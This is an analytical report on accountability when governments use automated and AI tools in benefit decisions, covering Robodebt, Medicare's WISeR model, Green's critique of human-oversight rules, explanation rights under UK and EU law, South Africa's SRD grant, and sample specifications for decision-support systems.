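Suppliers control the system's design, what they claim about its accuracy and how quickly they fix faults. They usually answer to the agency through a contract, and the claimant may not know their name. Lyu and colleagues' interviewees described councils as "at the mercy of vendors", who might not act on feedback in time. A council in that position will struggle to explain or correct its own decisions.

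Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, argues that accountability should start with design, authorisation and purchasing, because a reviewer at the end sees only the effects of goals and trade-offs that other people built in. He would require suppliers to show how their systems respect set limits before they win a contract. The article is an opinion piece about a hypothetical city whose AI adjusts its own intermediate goals, which goes well beyond proposing refusals. Purchasing still matters for simpler tools, because an agency whose contract does not secure access to error records may be unable to get them later.

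| Who | What they control | What they can fairly answer for | To whom, in the first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | Attention to the case, questions to the claimant, the recorded reasons | Ignoring evidence she had time to read; overriding without a reason; failing to report a known fault | Manager |
| Manager | Caseload, training time, checks, reactions to overrides | Targets that leave files unread; punishing disagreement | Senior owner |
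| Senior owner | Purpose, data, threshold, testing, monitoring, the power to stop | Foreseeable error patterns; launching without tests; faults that fall between teams | Agency head, auditor |
| Agency head or minister | Legal basis, budget, staffing, savings goals | Acting without legal authority; ignoring warnings; misleading parliament | Parliament, courts |
| Supplier | Design, accuracy claims, updates, disclosure of faults | Defects; false or untested claims; slow repairs | Agency, under the contract |

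The outcome can be wrong even if everyone in the table did their part reasonably. A tolerable matching rule, a tight but possible caseload and a slightly unclear screen can together produce many wrongful refusals. The senior owner should answer for how the parts work together, because nobody else sees all of them. The agency should always answer to the claimant, whatever it later finds out about individuals.

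### Robodebt

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the failure was mainly at the top. For years before the scheme, the Department of Human Services had compared benefit records with tax data, and compliance officers had manually reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches a year. Robodebt replaced much of the officers' work with a calculation, starting with pilots in 2015 and moving to an online platform in September 2016.

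The department estimated a person's fortnightly income by dividing her annual income by 26. If the estimate was higher than the income she had reported, the system automatically raised a debt, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. Benefits depended on actual fortnightly income, so the method failed for anyone whose work was irregular.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in all. She then loses her job and truthfully reports no income for 13 fortnights on benefit. The benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, so she is due the full amount and owes nothing. But the system averages her income over the year to A$1,000 a fortnight, and so calculates that she was due only A$50 a fortnight and owes A$5,850.

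Under Robodebt, no officer checked what the person had earned in each fortnight. The department left it to the person to disprove its figure, sometimes with years-old payslips, because the scheme reached back to the 2010-11 financial year. The rule itself was also unlawful, and a human applying it faithfully would have produced the same debts. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer whose reading of the later inquiry is therefore too narrow. He or she took its main message to be that there should have been a human in the loop.

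Senior people were warned from the start that the plan might need new legislation. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for policy, told the Department of Human Services this in January and February 2015. According to LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales, the social services minister, Scott Morrison, signed a document on 20 February that mentioned this possibility, and he agreed that officials should develop the proposal. The Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme found that the proposal sent to cabinet was misleading.

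The scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) recounts. Oversight bodies held several inquiries, and tribunal members repeatedly rejected income averaging in individual cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. A tribunal decision could free one person from a debt while the department kept using the same method on everyone else. The department did not stop raising debts based solely on averaging until November 2019.

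By then robodebt had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to InDaily Queensland's *Government follows robodebt report in full, meaning more humans at Centrelink* (2023). That is an average of nearly A$2,000 each. Mothers told the Royal Commission about children who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

The government as a whole bore the first consequences. A court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and a settlement worth A$1.2 billion followed in 2020 (The New Daily, 2023). Most of that sum was refunds and cancelled debts. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

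Establishing what individuals had done took longer. The Royal Commission began in August 2022 under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland. It heard 115 witnesses and received more than 958,000 documents from the government, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). In its July 2023 report, the commission found that Morrison had allowed cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejected. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 current and former public servants, including two former department heads, had breached the code of conduct 97 times. The two former heads had already left the public service, so it could not discipline them.

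The Royal Commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which decided in June 2024 not to investigate. The anti-corruption commission's inspector criticised how it had made that decision, an independent reviewer then looked at the matter again, and in February 2025 the anti-corruption commission announced that it would investigate.

Frontline staff did not take most of the blame, although Elish's argument might have led one to expect that they would. The long inquiry made Robodebt more like the Therac-25 than like Three Mile Island. For the first four years, though, the people who received the notices bore the burden of a failure they could not control. Every forum that could have stopped the scheme early either reviewed one case at a time or depended on the ministers and departments that wanted it.

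The Royal Commission recommended that Australia consider a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions, with a clear route to review, plain-language explanations and published business rules that independent experts could examine. The government accepted the report's recommendations in November 2023. The 2026 disability insurance bill, which would let computers exercise discretion, shows that safeguards are still disputed.

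### When a contractor's pay depends on savings

The Australian government hoped that Robodebt would save billions of dollars. Medicare, the American public health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, is testing an arrangement in which the reviewing company itself earns more when spending falls. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, started this test, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, in January 2026 in six states: Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It is due to run until the end of 2031.

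Under CMS's published terms, technology companies use AI and other tools to check whether certain treatments meet Medicare's existing coverage rules. The treatments include skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis. The terms exclude emergency care. A doctor can request approval in advance or treat the patient and have the claim reviewed before payment. A licensed clinician, not the software, must make any decision that a request does not meet the rules.

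CMS pays each company a share of the spending that its reviews avert, adjusted for quality, including how quickly the company responds. Suppose the share is 10% and a company reviews 1,000 requests for a $5,000 treatment. Refusing 120 requests instead of 100 would avert another $100,000 and earn the company another $10,000 before adjustments. The extra refusals might all be correct, since some of the treatments under review have a history of waste and fraud, so the payment formula alone doesn't show that anyone has wrongly lost treatment.

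The clinician may have the expertise and authority to disagree with the software, but she works for a company that gains when a refusal stands, which affects how well her review works as a safeguard. She should answer for each refusal she approves. CMS chose the payment formula, so it should answer for whether the formula pushes refusals too high. It could check by having independent clinicians review a random sample of refusals and approvals, since counting successful appeals would miss patients who gave up. It could also take back the company's share of any refusal the reviewers find wrong.

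### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that the usual rules put accountability in the wrong place. He collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies that deal with human oversight of algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". His argument runs as follows:

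1. Governments permit risky algorithms on the condition that a person oversees them.
2. People cannot reliably do the oversight that these policies assign to them.
3. The condition therefore leaves the risks in place while reassuring the public and policymakers that the system is safe.
4. When something goes wrong, agency leaders and suppliers can blame the person who was supposed to catch it.
5. An agency should therefore have to justify a system with evidence, and win public approval, before using it.

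Green bases his claim that people cannot oversee algorithms on research showing that they follow wrong advice, override good advice and remain prone to automation bias after training. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. Green also sees a contradiction in agencies buying an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then asking the same staff to spot its mistakes.

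Green's main example of false reassurance is *State v. Loomis* (2016). The Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about errors and bias in a tool that predicts reoffending, but allowed judges to consider its scores when sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score has no use if it may not change any sentence, and that a score that does change sentences needs to be good enough for that purpose. In another example, the Austrian employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, then called the result a mere second opinion when critics objected.

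Green describes a wrongful arrest in Detroit after a facial recognition system picked the wrong man. The three companies behind the technology blamed the police investigation, and so did the police chief, who said that the detective and a commanding officer had been disciplined. According to Green, the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective should have checked the match, but the chief had chosen to give detectives such an unreliable tool.

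Green's alternative has two stages. An agency first writes a report showing that the algorithm suits the decision and that any human oversight works. Some uses, such as police facial recognition, he would ban outright. For the rest, he considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Algorithm not trustworthy** | Mainly or only humans; the algorithm helps only where rigorous research shows a benefit | Only humans |
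| **Algorithm trustworthy** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only humans; the algorithm helps only where rigorous research shows a benefit |

If people will work with the algorithm, the agency would test them together before launch. Researchers would start with members of the public, because those experiments are quick and cheap, and then test the officials who would use the system. Monitoring would continue after launch. In the second stage, the agency would publish its report, and an elected body or a public consultation process would have to approve it. Green's model for cities is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology.

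### How well the argument holds up

In the Colorado child protection trial, social workers made better choices when they could see a risk score. This is the clearest evidence against a blanket claim that people cannot work well with algorithms. Green accepts that better design may improve oversight, and he cites an earlier study in which child welfare staff caught many of an algorithm's errors. So the claim is best read as a default assumption that an agency can rebut with a test. Colorado ran the kind of test he wants, and the result supports his call for testing more than it supports his pessimism about how well people work with algorithms.

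Green's evidence that human oversight rules give false reassurance is thinner. Loomis and Detroit show that courts and police chiefs sometimes use human oversight as an excuse, but he does not measure whether agencies with such rules scrutinise their systems less than agencies without them. The rules can also increase scrutiny. In Austria, doubts about whether counsellors would really make the decisions helped the data protection authority stop the employment service's algorithm before its compulsory launch. The final court ruling accepted the planned safeguards largely on the basis of their written description, which is closer to the false reassurance Green fears.

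Green also argues that even effective oversight would legitimise unjust systems and make them harder to oppose. If both weak and strong oversight count against an algorithm, the objection is to the algorithm's purpose, and he needs a separate argument for that. He has one for police facial recognition, but it does not easily apply to software that checks a claimant's rent figure.

Public approval does not guarantee protection either. Cabinet approved Robodebt as a budget measure with a promise of large savings, and many voters might have supported a crackdown on benefit fraud. Public approval would have protected claimants only if the government had first published honest evidence about the averaging method and its legal basis. Comparing averaged income with payslips in a few hundred old files would have exposed the problem. Green's requirement for evidence therefore seems more valuable than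 the vote that follows it, particularly for people the majority distrusts.

Agencies will object that claimants wait longer while testing goes on. Small councils may not have the staff to run an experiment. One interviewee told Lyu and colleagues that only 2% of the local public sector workforce has a background in digital work or data. Councils that want the same product could share one trial, but each would still have to check that its officials have enough time to use the product as the trial participants did.

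Green would still hold officials accountable, but less so if the agency should not have used the system or if no one could reasonably have done the oversight. Test results can help in applying that standard. If officials in the agency's own trial missed most of the planted errors, a manager has little justification for disciplining an official who missed a similar error in a real case. The senior owner who read those results and launched the system anyway has much more to explain.

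## Reasons, records and appeals

An agency can study its own test results, but a claimant usually has only the refusal letter. If the letter leaves out what the agency believed about her, she cannot show that the agency was wrong, and nobody there has to answer for the mistake.

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that an agency must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments, because an eligible person may have nothing to live on while waiting for one. New York City had given recipients seven days' notice and let them object in writing, but they could get a hearing only after the payments had stopped. Under the ruling, the agency must tell recipients in good time why it intends to stop the payments, and let them present evidence and question the witnesses against them. The person who decides must be impartial, cannot have made the decision under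 review, and must give reasons and name the evidence relied on.

*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) includes a hearing record from CalFresh, California's version of SNAP, in which a man kept his benefit while he appealed. San Diego County told him on 30 June 2020 that the benefit would stop on 31 July because his income was too high. He asked for a hearing on 6 July, and the benefit continued until the decision. He lost, so he may have had to pay that money back.

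The Court does not require a hearing before every benefit is stopped. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it let the government stop disability benefits first and hold the hearing later. It weighed what the person stood to lose, the risk of a mistake and how much additional procedure would reduce that risk, and the cost to the government. Disability benefits did not depend on financial need, and decisions about them relied largely on medical reports. The same weighing suggests that a simple question can sometimes serve much of the purpose of a hearing. If software often matches people to the wrong bank account, asking "Is this account yours?" before refusing a benefit would cost the government little and catch many of the mistakes.

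When AI has advised the official, the claimant also needs to know that it was used and what part it played. Software may have found a bank account that the official then checked with the bank, or it may have proposed the refusal and written the only summary the official read. A claimant would challenge these two refusals differently, but cannot tell which one happened from a standard line that the agency "may use automated tools".

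### Rights that depend on who decided

Article 22C of the UK GDPR, which the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* introduced, sets out the safeguards for significant automated decisions: information, a chance to comment, a way to contest the decision and human intervention. It does not require reasons specific to the person's case or guarantee a chance to comment before the decision takes effect, but ministers can add such requirements by regulation. While the law was still a bill, the Public Law Project, a British legal charity, warned MPs that the article could be a missed opportunity to improve and clarify the safeguards.

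EU law is more detailed about the explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone company had refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit score. Dun & Bradstreet, which produced the score, told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court, what Dun & Bradstreet told her even suggested that she was creditworthy.

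An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought CK needed the mathematical formula and her value for each factor, among other things. The EU judges ruled that a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that CK can understand which of her data it used and contest the result. A general account of how the product works would therefore not be enough. Trade secrets can limit what she sees, but they cannot justify refusing her all information.

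The GDPR's right to an explanation applies only to automated decisions under Article 22. It does not apply when a benefits official makes the actual decision, unless the automated score itself counts as the decision, as it did in the SCHUFA case.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets a person ask an agency for a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, even when a human took the decision. It covers decisions based on the output of most kinds of high-risk system, if they have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not cover tools outside the high-risk category, such as software that only indexes her file.

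It is unclear whether a benefit claimant can rely on Article 86 yet. The EU does not appear to have postponed Article 86 itself, but the article depends on the high-risk category, whose rules do not apply to benefits until 2 December 2027. A separate duty to tell people that a high-risk system helped decide their case also begins then.

| Right | Software alone decided | Official decided with AI advice |
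|---|---|---|
| UK Article 22C safeguards | Apply | Lapse |
| Explanation under the GDPR | Applies | Lapses, unless the score itself counts as the decision |
| Explanation under Article 86 | Applies to high-risk systems where other EU law does not already give the right | Applies to high-risk systems |
| Access to one's own personal data | Applies | Applies |
| Reasons and appeal under benefits law | Apply | Apply |

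Because of the British gap, the claimant has to argue that the official's involvement was not meaningful before she can claim the Article 22C safeguards. The agency holds the evidence for that, such as a log showing that he confirmed the refusal after two minutes, and she may not know that software was involved at all. The agency also owes her less if it describes its process as human, whether or not that is true.

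Someone who receives an adverse decision from a human official can still ask for written reasons and appeal. But if those reasons leave out the software's role, they can lead the person to challenge the wrong problem. An agency can choose to prevent this by giving everyone who receives an adverse decision the same account of what the AI did.

### What the agency should record

The agency can give that explanation only if it kept a record when the official decided. The table shows such a record for the woman in the earlier example, whose claim an official refused because of £18,000 in somebody else's account.

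| What to record | Entry in this case |
|---|---|
| Recommendation and system version | "Refuse: savings of £18,000 exceed the limit." Account matcher 4.2, 3 March, 10:14 |
| What the official saw | The claim form and the software's summary; she did not open the bank record |
| What she added | Nothing |
| Whether she agreed | Yes |
| Her own reason | "Bank record shows £18,000 in the claimant's name" |

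A reviewer could see at once that the refusal is weak, because the official cites a bank record she never opened. If the reviewer had only the official's signature and reason, the refusal would look well founded.

Software can fill in the first two rows and log whether the official agreed, so she only has to write what she added and why. The software should save the recommendation itself, because running the system again later may give a different answer. A language model can summarise the same file differently the next day, and an agency that retrains its risk model every three months may have replaced it twice by the time a tribunal hears the case.

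### Two refusal letters

The agency could send the woman this letter:

> We have refused your claim because you do not meet the financial conditions. We may use automated tools to help us make decisions. If you disagree, you can ask us to look at the decision again.

The letter is polite and discloses the use of automation, but it is useless to her. She doesn't know whether the problem is her savings, her wages or a partner the agency thinks she has. She might send three months of payslips, which would not help. A better letter would read:

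> We have refused your claim because you cannot get this benefit if you have savings above £16,000. We believe you had £18,000 on 1 March in a Northway Bank account ending 4471. Our software found the account by matching your name and date of birth, and proposed a refusal. An official agreed after reading the software's summary. She did not open the bank record. If the account is not yours or the amount is wrong, tell us by 14 April. You can send new evidence. A different official will look at your claim again and can change the decision. If you still disagree, you can appeal to an independent tribunal.

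She can answer this in one sentence by saying she has never had an account at that bank. Showing only the last four digits lets her recognise an account of her own without giving her a stranger's full details.

Few agencies would want to admit that the official did not open the bank record. An agency embarrassed to write this should have her open the record before she refuses anyone. It should also ask claimants whether the facts are right before it decides, since this claimant would then have replied before losing seven weeks' money.

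### Why an explanation of a score is not a legal reason

Suppose a model gives a benefits claim a risk score of 87 and lists the factors that raised it most: three addresses in two years, self-employment and a recent change of bank. The list may describe the model accurately, but moving house is not a ground for refusal under any benefits law. A legal reason consists of a rule, the fact that meets it and the evidence for that fact.

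Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla make a similar distinction. Technical researchers usually judge an explanation by how faithfully it describes the model or how well users understand it, whereas a tribunal asks whether the reason can be traced to the law and whether the person can challenge it.

In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the EU judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK, who had been refused a phone contract, how far different data would have changed her result. That works reasonably well for a phone contract, because a company may generally choose its customers by credit score. For a benefit, "you would have passed if you had not moved" would be clear but would give no legal ground for refusing it. The record should still include an explanation of the model, since it may reveal that nationality raised the score.

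Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla also tried to check reasons by machine. A language model turned the CalFresh rules into logical statements, each linked to its source, and did the same with the reason in each notice. A solver, which tests whether a set of statements can all be true together, then compared the reason, facts and outcome with the rules.

The study used 50 cases from published hearing decisions. Its faulty examples kept each reason but reversed the outcome, so that "your income is too high" now supported an approval. The system correctly distinguished sound notices from faulty ones about 98% of the time. It was less precise at naming the rule involved, with scores ranging from 0.51 for income cases to 0.83 for citizenship cases, where 1 is perfect.

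This test is easy to pass, because an agency is unlikely to approve someone for earning too much. Real notices are more likely to contain a wrong figure or overlook an exception. The San Diego notice said that the man's gross income exceeded the limit for a household of one. That sentence passes the test, although it gives no figures.

The county had counted $728.11 a month in wages and $1,950.30 in unemployment benefit. At the hearing, the man said he had been told that the unemployment benefit would not count. A notice with both amounts would have shown him exactly what he disagreed with. The researchers say their system tests the explanation, not whether the decision was right, so its best use is probably to catch contradictory letters before they go out.

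### Visa refusals in Canada

People can still be unsure about a system that is well documented. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the Canadian government's documents about its software for sorting visitor visa applications with what applicants wrote on Reddit.

The software sorts applications by complexity and can find that an applicant meets the eligibility criteria. Only officers can refuse an applicant, and they do not see the software's rules or analysis. The government rated the system as having a moderate impact. The system keeps audit trails and override logs, but much of this material is not public. Government reviewers praised the model, a decision tree, for its transparency.

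Applicants saw little of that transparency. One Reddit user described a friend who wanted to change planes in Canada, with a layover of about four hours, and had reported having C$1,500 for the stop. The refusal letter said his finances were "insufficient to support the stated purpose of travel", but not how much would have been enough. Others asked whether owning property or holding an American visa would help, and pieced together the likely criteria from each other's refusals.

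The researchers collected 3,227 posts from five forums, but only about 5% were in groups specifically about these visas. People who post about a refusal may be unusually confused or angry, so the study cannot show how common the problem is. The vague letters also cannot be attributed to the software, since officers write the refusals without seeing its analysis. One more sentence from the officer would probably have been more useful to the man with the layover than a full explanation of the algorithm.

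The software may matter more for how long people wait. It speeds up routine applications but does little to speed up complicated ones. One applicant wrote that the official processing time had risen from around 210 days to over 390. Someone who needs her mother there for a birth in November can lose the visit because of the delay and have no refusal to appeal.

### An appeal without new evidence

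South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant shows that an appeal process can be unable to correct a mistake. The grant began in May 2020 and pays R370 a month to about eight million people with little or no income. Software checks applicants against government databases and their bank accounts.

The databases were unreliable from the start. allAfrica's *20 Years of Sassa* reports that 2.1 million of the 3.3 million early rejections happened because the applicant appeared in the unemployment insurance database. The agency later said that up to 85% of those rejections (almost 1.8 million) may have been wrong.

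From April 2022 people could apply only online, and the bank check overrode any database that conflicted with it. The check showed deposits but not what they were for. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley points out in Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that the money might have been a loan or someone else's.

Under rules dating from August 2021, people could not submit new evidence when they appealed. A woman who had received money to buy a neighbour's groceries could not support her appeal with a note from the neighbour. The reviewer would see the same deposit and probably reach the same result.

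Two campaigning organisations challenged the rules in the High Court of South Africa in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025). The state conceded that appeals did not allow further evidence. Judge Twala wrote that the appeal process was too narrow and should become a complete rehearing. He found several regulations unconstitutional. According to Gaffley, these included the regulations that authorised the automated checks. He also ordered the government to accept applications in person and to stop counting gifts and one-off payments as income.

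According to the judgment, approvals fell from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April. The government had also lowered the income limit from R595 to R350, so the fall does not show how many people the software wrongly excluded.

The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's appeal on 25 August 2026. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports that the state's lawyer said replacing automation with human processing would cause "administrative paralysis". He accepted that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, but said they could appeal and have their information corrected. That argument is hard to reconcile with the state's earlier concession. The court reserved judgment. According to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*, the Department of Social Development says it cannot finalise its proposed policy on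 basic income support until the court rules.

The state's concern about scale is reasonable. The system checks about 15 million people every month, so one minute of human attention for each would take 250,000 hours a month. But the agency could keep the automated checks and have staff review new evidence only when someone disputes the result.

### Why reversal rates mislead

According to Roberts (2026), the South African applicants said that the databases were wrong 33% of the time while 99% of appeals failed, and called these figures a "massive red flag". No court has confirmed the numbers. On its own, a 99% failure rate could equally be evidence that the agency is nearly always right.

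The invented figures below show that a reversal rate is a poor measure of accuracy. In each row, an agency refuses 10,000 claims, 1,000 of them wrongly, and 180 of the correctly refused claimants appeal. The fair appeals reverse every wrong refusal that is challenged and no correct ones.

| Letter and appeal | Wrongly refused people who appeal | All appeals | Reversed | Reversal rate | Wrong refusals that remain |
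|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague letter, fair appeal | 80 | 260 | 80 | 31% | 920 |
| Clear letter, fair appeal | 300 | 480 | 300 | 63% | 700 |
| Clear letter, no new evidence | 300 | 480 | 5 | 1% | 995 |

The agency makes the same number of mistakes in every row. Clearer letters double the reversal rate because more wrongly refused people realise they have a case. If managers are judged on keeping reversals low, they have a reason to write vague letters and restrict evidence.

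People who appeal are more likely than those who don't to have an adviser, a good command of the language and enough money to get through the wait. If people with severe depression hardly ever appeal when they are wrongly refused, the appeal figures will include few of these errors, however many there are.

To estimate its error rate, the agency has to review refusals that nobody challenged. If it sampled 400 of the 10,000 refusals at random, it would expect to find about 40 wrong ones, which would put the true rate between roughly 7% and 13%. The reviewers would need to contact the claimants, because a file that contains someone else's bank account can still look consistent.

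Successful appeals are more useful for finding the cause of a mistake than for counting mistakes. Suppose 12 people successfully appeal refused payments because the software matched them to a stranger's account. If the agency corrects only those 12 cases, as the Australian government did with individual Robodebt appeals, the software will keep producing wrong refusals. With good records, the agency can search for every refusal that relied on version 4.2 of the account matcher and perhaps find 140. It can then check them all and pay what it owes, including to people who never appealed.

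## A written specification for a benefit claim and a fraud review

An agency can trace and correct wrong refusals only if it decided beforehand what the software may do, what officials record and who can switch the software off. The two example specifications below put those decisions in writing. Their figures and job titles are invented, and an agency would have to adapt the specifications to its own law and caseload.

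**Illustration 1: a new claim for a means-tested benefit**

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Permitted outputs | Approval in full, if the conditions are fixed and the records agree. For every other claim, a list of findings, each with the condition, the fact and a link to the source: "Savings limit £16,000. Bank record shows £18,000, page 4." |
| Never | Refuse, reduce, stop or reclaim a benefit; judge honesty; show a score; draft a letter before the official has recorded an outcome |
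| Official's task | Read the original documents, ask the claimant about any fact that would reduce the award, decide, and name the deciding fact |
| Official's powers | Reject any finding, ask for evidence, and pay, all without a manager's approval |
| Order | Documents first, then the official's provisional outcome, then the findings, then the decision |
| Time | 27 minutes on average: 20 to read, 2 for the provisional outcome, 5 to decide and record. At most 16 claims a day. Calls to claimants count separately |
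| Escalation | To a senior official within one working day if accounts conflict, the claimant may be at risk of harm, or the claimant asks |
| Owner | The Director of Claims, by name, who can switch the system off without the supplier's consent |
| Suspension | The same day if the software refuses or cuts an award by itself. Within five working days if 32 of the 400 recommendations checked each quarter are wrong, or if officials catch fewer than 134 of 200 planted errors. Officials then work from the documents alone |

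**Illustration 2: a review of a claim already in payment**

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Permitted outputs | A ranking that selects 90% of reviews (the other 10% are random); one checkable reason for each selection; the share of similar flags that proved right |
| Never | Stop a payment, suggest fraud, trigger a home visit, or keep a risk label after the review closes |
| Official's task | Do the same standard check on every claim, record the findings, then test the reason for selection. Look for underpayments too |
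| Official's powers | Close a review without a manager's approval |
| Order | Claim and evidence first, then the official's findings, then the reason or the words "chosen at random" |
| Time | 60 minutes: 45 for the standard check, 15 for the reason. At most seven reviews a day |
| Escalation | Suspected fraud goes to a second official, who sees the evidence but not the flag or the first official's view. Only a senior official may suspend a payment, after staff have tried to reach the claimant by phone and letter |
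| Owner | The Head of Payment Accuracy, by name, who has no personal savings target |
| Suspension | The same day if a payment stops without an official's decision. Within five working days if flagged claims are wrong no more often than random ones, or if the model flags one group's correct claims more than 1.25 times as often as the largest group's. All reviews are then random |

### Before or after the official's first view

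An official who first reads the AI's finding, "savings over the limit", will probably search the file for savings and may never ask whose account it is. If she has already written "pay in full", the finding conflicts with her decision, which gives her a reason to check it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, cite earlier research in which requiring people to decide before seeing the AI's advice could reduce over-reliance. The agency also gets a record of every time an official changes her decision after seeing the finding.

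If recording a provisional outcome takes two minutes, 20,000 claims a year will take 667 hours. Officials may also defend a view because they have written it down, and an official in a hurry can type anything to make the findings appear. Having officials record an outcome before they see the findings still seems worthwhile for claims that could end in a refusal, but an agency should test it. It could show the findings first to a random half of its officials for six months and compare how many wrong findings each half accepted.

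For advances, DWP goes further and never shows the official the risk rating. The campaign group Foxglove obtained an explanation of a DWP fraud algorithm that also sends caseworkers a random mix of high-scoring and low-scoring cases. Foxglove concluded in *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* that the algorithm did not influence the outcome of the caseworker's review. That is a reasonable reading of the design, but Foxglove relied on DWP's explanation and did not test what caseworkers did.

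### A score, a category or only the facts

Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, asked crowd workers to judge whether sentences written by AI were accurate. An AI assistant gave different groups different amounts of help. These are the workers' accuracy rates on the 280 sentences where the assistant was least confident:

| What workers saw | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|
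| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and a verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

Showing workers the evidence alone helped when the assistant was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Showing the verdict and reasoning helped more when the assistant was right, but did more harm when it was wrong. In a later round, when the workers were more practiced, evidence no longer made a clear difference, and the full output with a confidence score made them less accurate. Experienced benefit officials might therefore gain little from the findings, although checking single sentences is very different from deciding a claim.

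These results are the main reason the first specification permits facts but no score. In a benefit with fixed rules, however, facts and verdict are hard to separate. Anyone who reads that the limit is £16,000 and the account holds £18,000 knows the system would refuse the claim. That finding is in effect a recommendation, so the provisional outcome has to provide some of the protection.

Another option is to show the official a case for paying and a case for refusing. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried something similar by showing crowd workers an AI model's two most likely answers, each with an explanation. On questions where the model's confidence was low, accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The gain came mostly where the model was right, with no significant improvement where it was wrong. Showing both cases may look fairer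 without helping officials catch mistakes.

Scores are easier to justify in the fraud review than in the benefit claim. An agency cannot choose among a million claims without ranking them, and the Colorado child protection teams made good use of a score that condensed a long family history. The second specification therefore allows a ranking but does not show it to the investigator. The investigator instead sees the share of similar flags that proved right, because a category such as "high risk", though simpler to read than a number, hides how often the label is wrong.

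### Mandatory or optional consultation

Both specifications require the official to open the system's output before closing the case. If this were optional, she might open it only for claimants she already doubted and mostly use it to find grounds for refusal. Two people with the same facts could also get different treatment because one official likes the software and the other ignores it.

The argument for making consultation optional is that officials who must open every list will soon click through it. The Colorado teams consulted their score in most cases without having to, but the trial had no compulsory group, so it can't show which approach works better. Voluntary use also helps the owner judge the tool, since one that staff stop opening is probably not helping them. An agency that makes consultation compulsory loses that information, but could replace it by adding a button for marking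 a finding as useless and counting the clicks each month.

### One official or a team

Several people judging separately tend to be more accurate than one person. In the study by Jain and colleagues, unaided workers were right about 75% of the time, and the majority view of five or six of them was right about 81%.

Suppose an official misses 30% of the system's mistakes. If a second official, who also misses 30%, reads every file independently, both would miss only 9% of the mistakes, provided that their errors are unrelated. Their errors will usually be related, because the same convincing bank record can mislead both. If the second official misses 70% of what the first missed, 21% of the system's mistakes still get through. The second reading would take another 9,000 hours a year for 20,000 claims.

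That time is hard to justify for a dispute about £10 of rent, but easier to justify before an agency accuses someone of fraud, so the second specification requires another reader at that point. Discussion could add something that separate readings lack, as it may have done in Colorado, but a confident senior colleague can also talk a junior one out of a correct doubt. Recording both views before the officials talk keeps that doubt on file.

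### Testing whether officials catch mistakes

Suppose the system makes 20,000 recommendations a year to officials and 5% of them, or 1,000, are wrong. To estimate how many the officials catch, the agency plants 50 invented claims with wrong recommendations among the real ones. The officials catch 35, or 70%. At that rate, about 300 mistakes a year reach claimants.

Fifty cases are too few for a firm estimate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 81%, so the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 190 to 440. A test four times as large roughly halves the interval:

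| Planted errors | Caught | 95% interval | Mistakes that reach claimants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35 | 56–81% | 190–440 |
| 200 | 140 | 63–76% | 240–370 |
| 800 | 560 | 67–73% | 270–330 |

The size of the test matters most when something depends on the result. The first specification requires the whole interval to lie above 60%, so the burden is on the agency to show that its officials are good enough. Officials who really catch 70% would pass a 50-case test about one time in three. With 200 cases, they would pass about 84% of the time, while officials who catch 60% would pass about 3% of the time. The larger test takes 90 hours of officials' time a year, about 1% of the time they spend on real claims.

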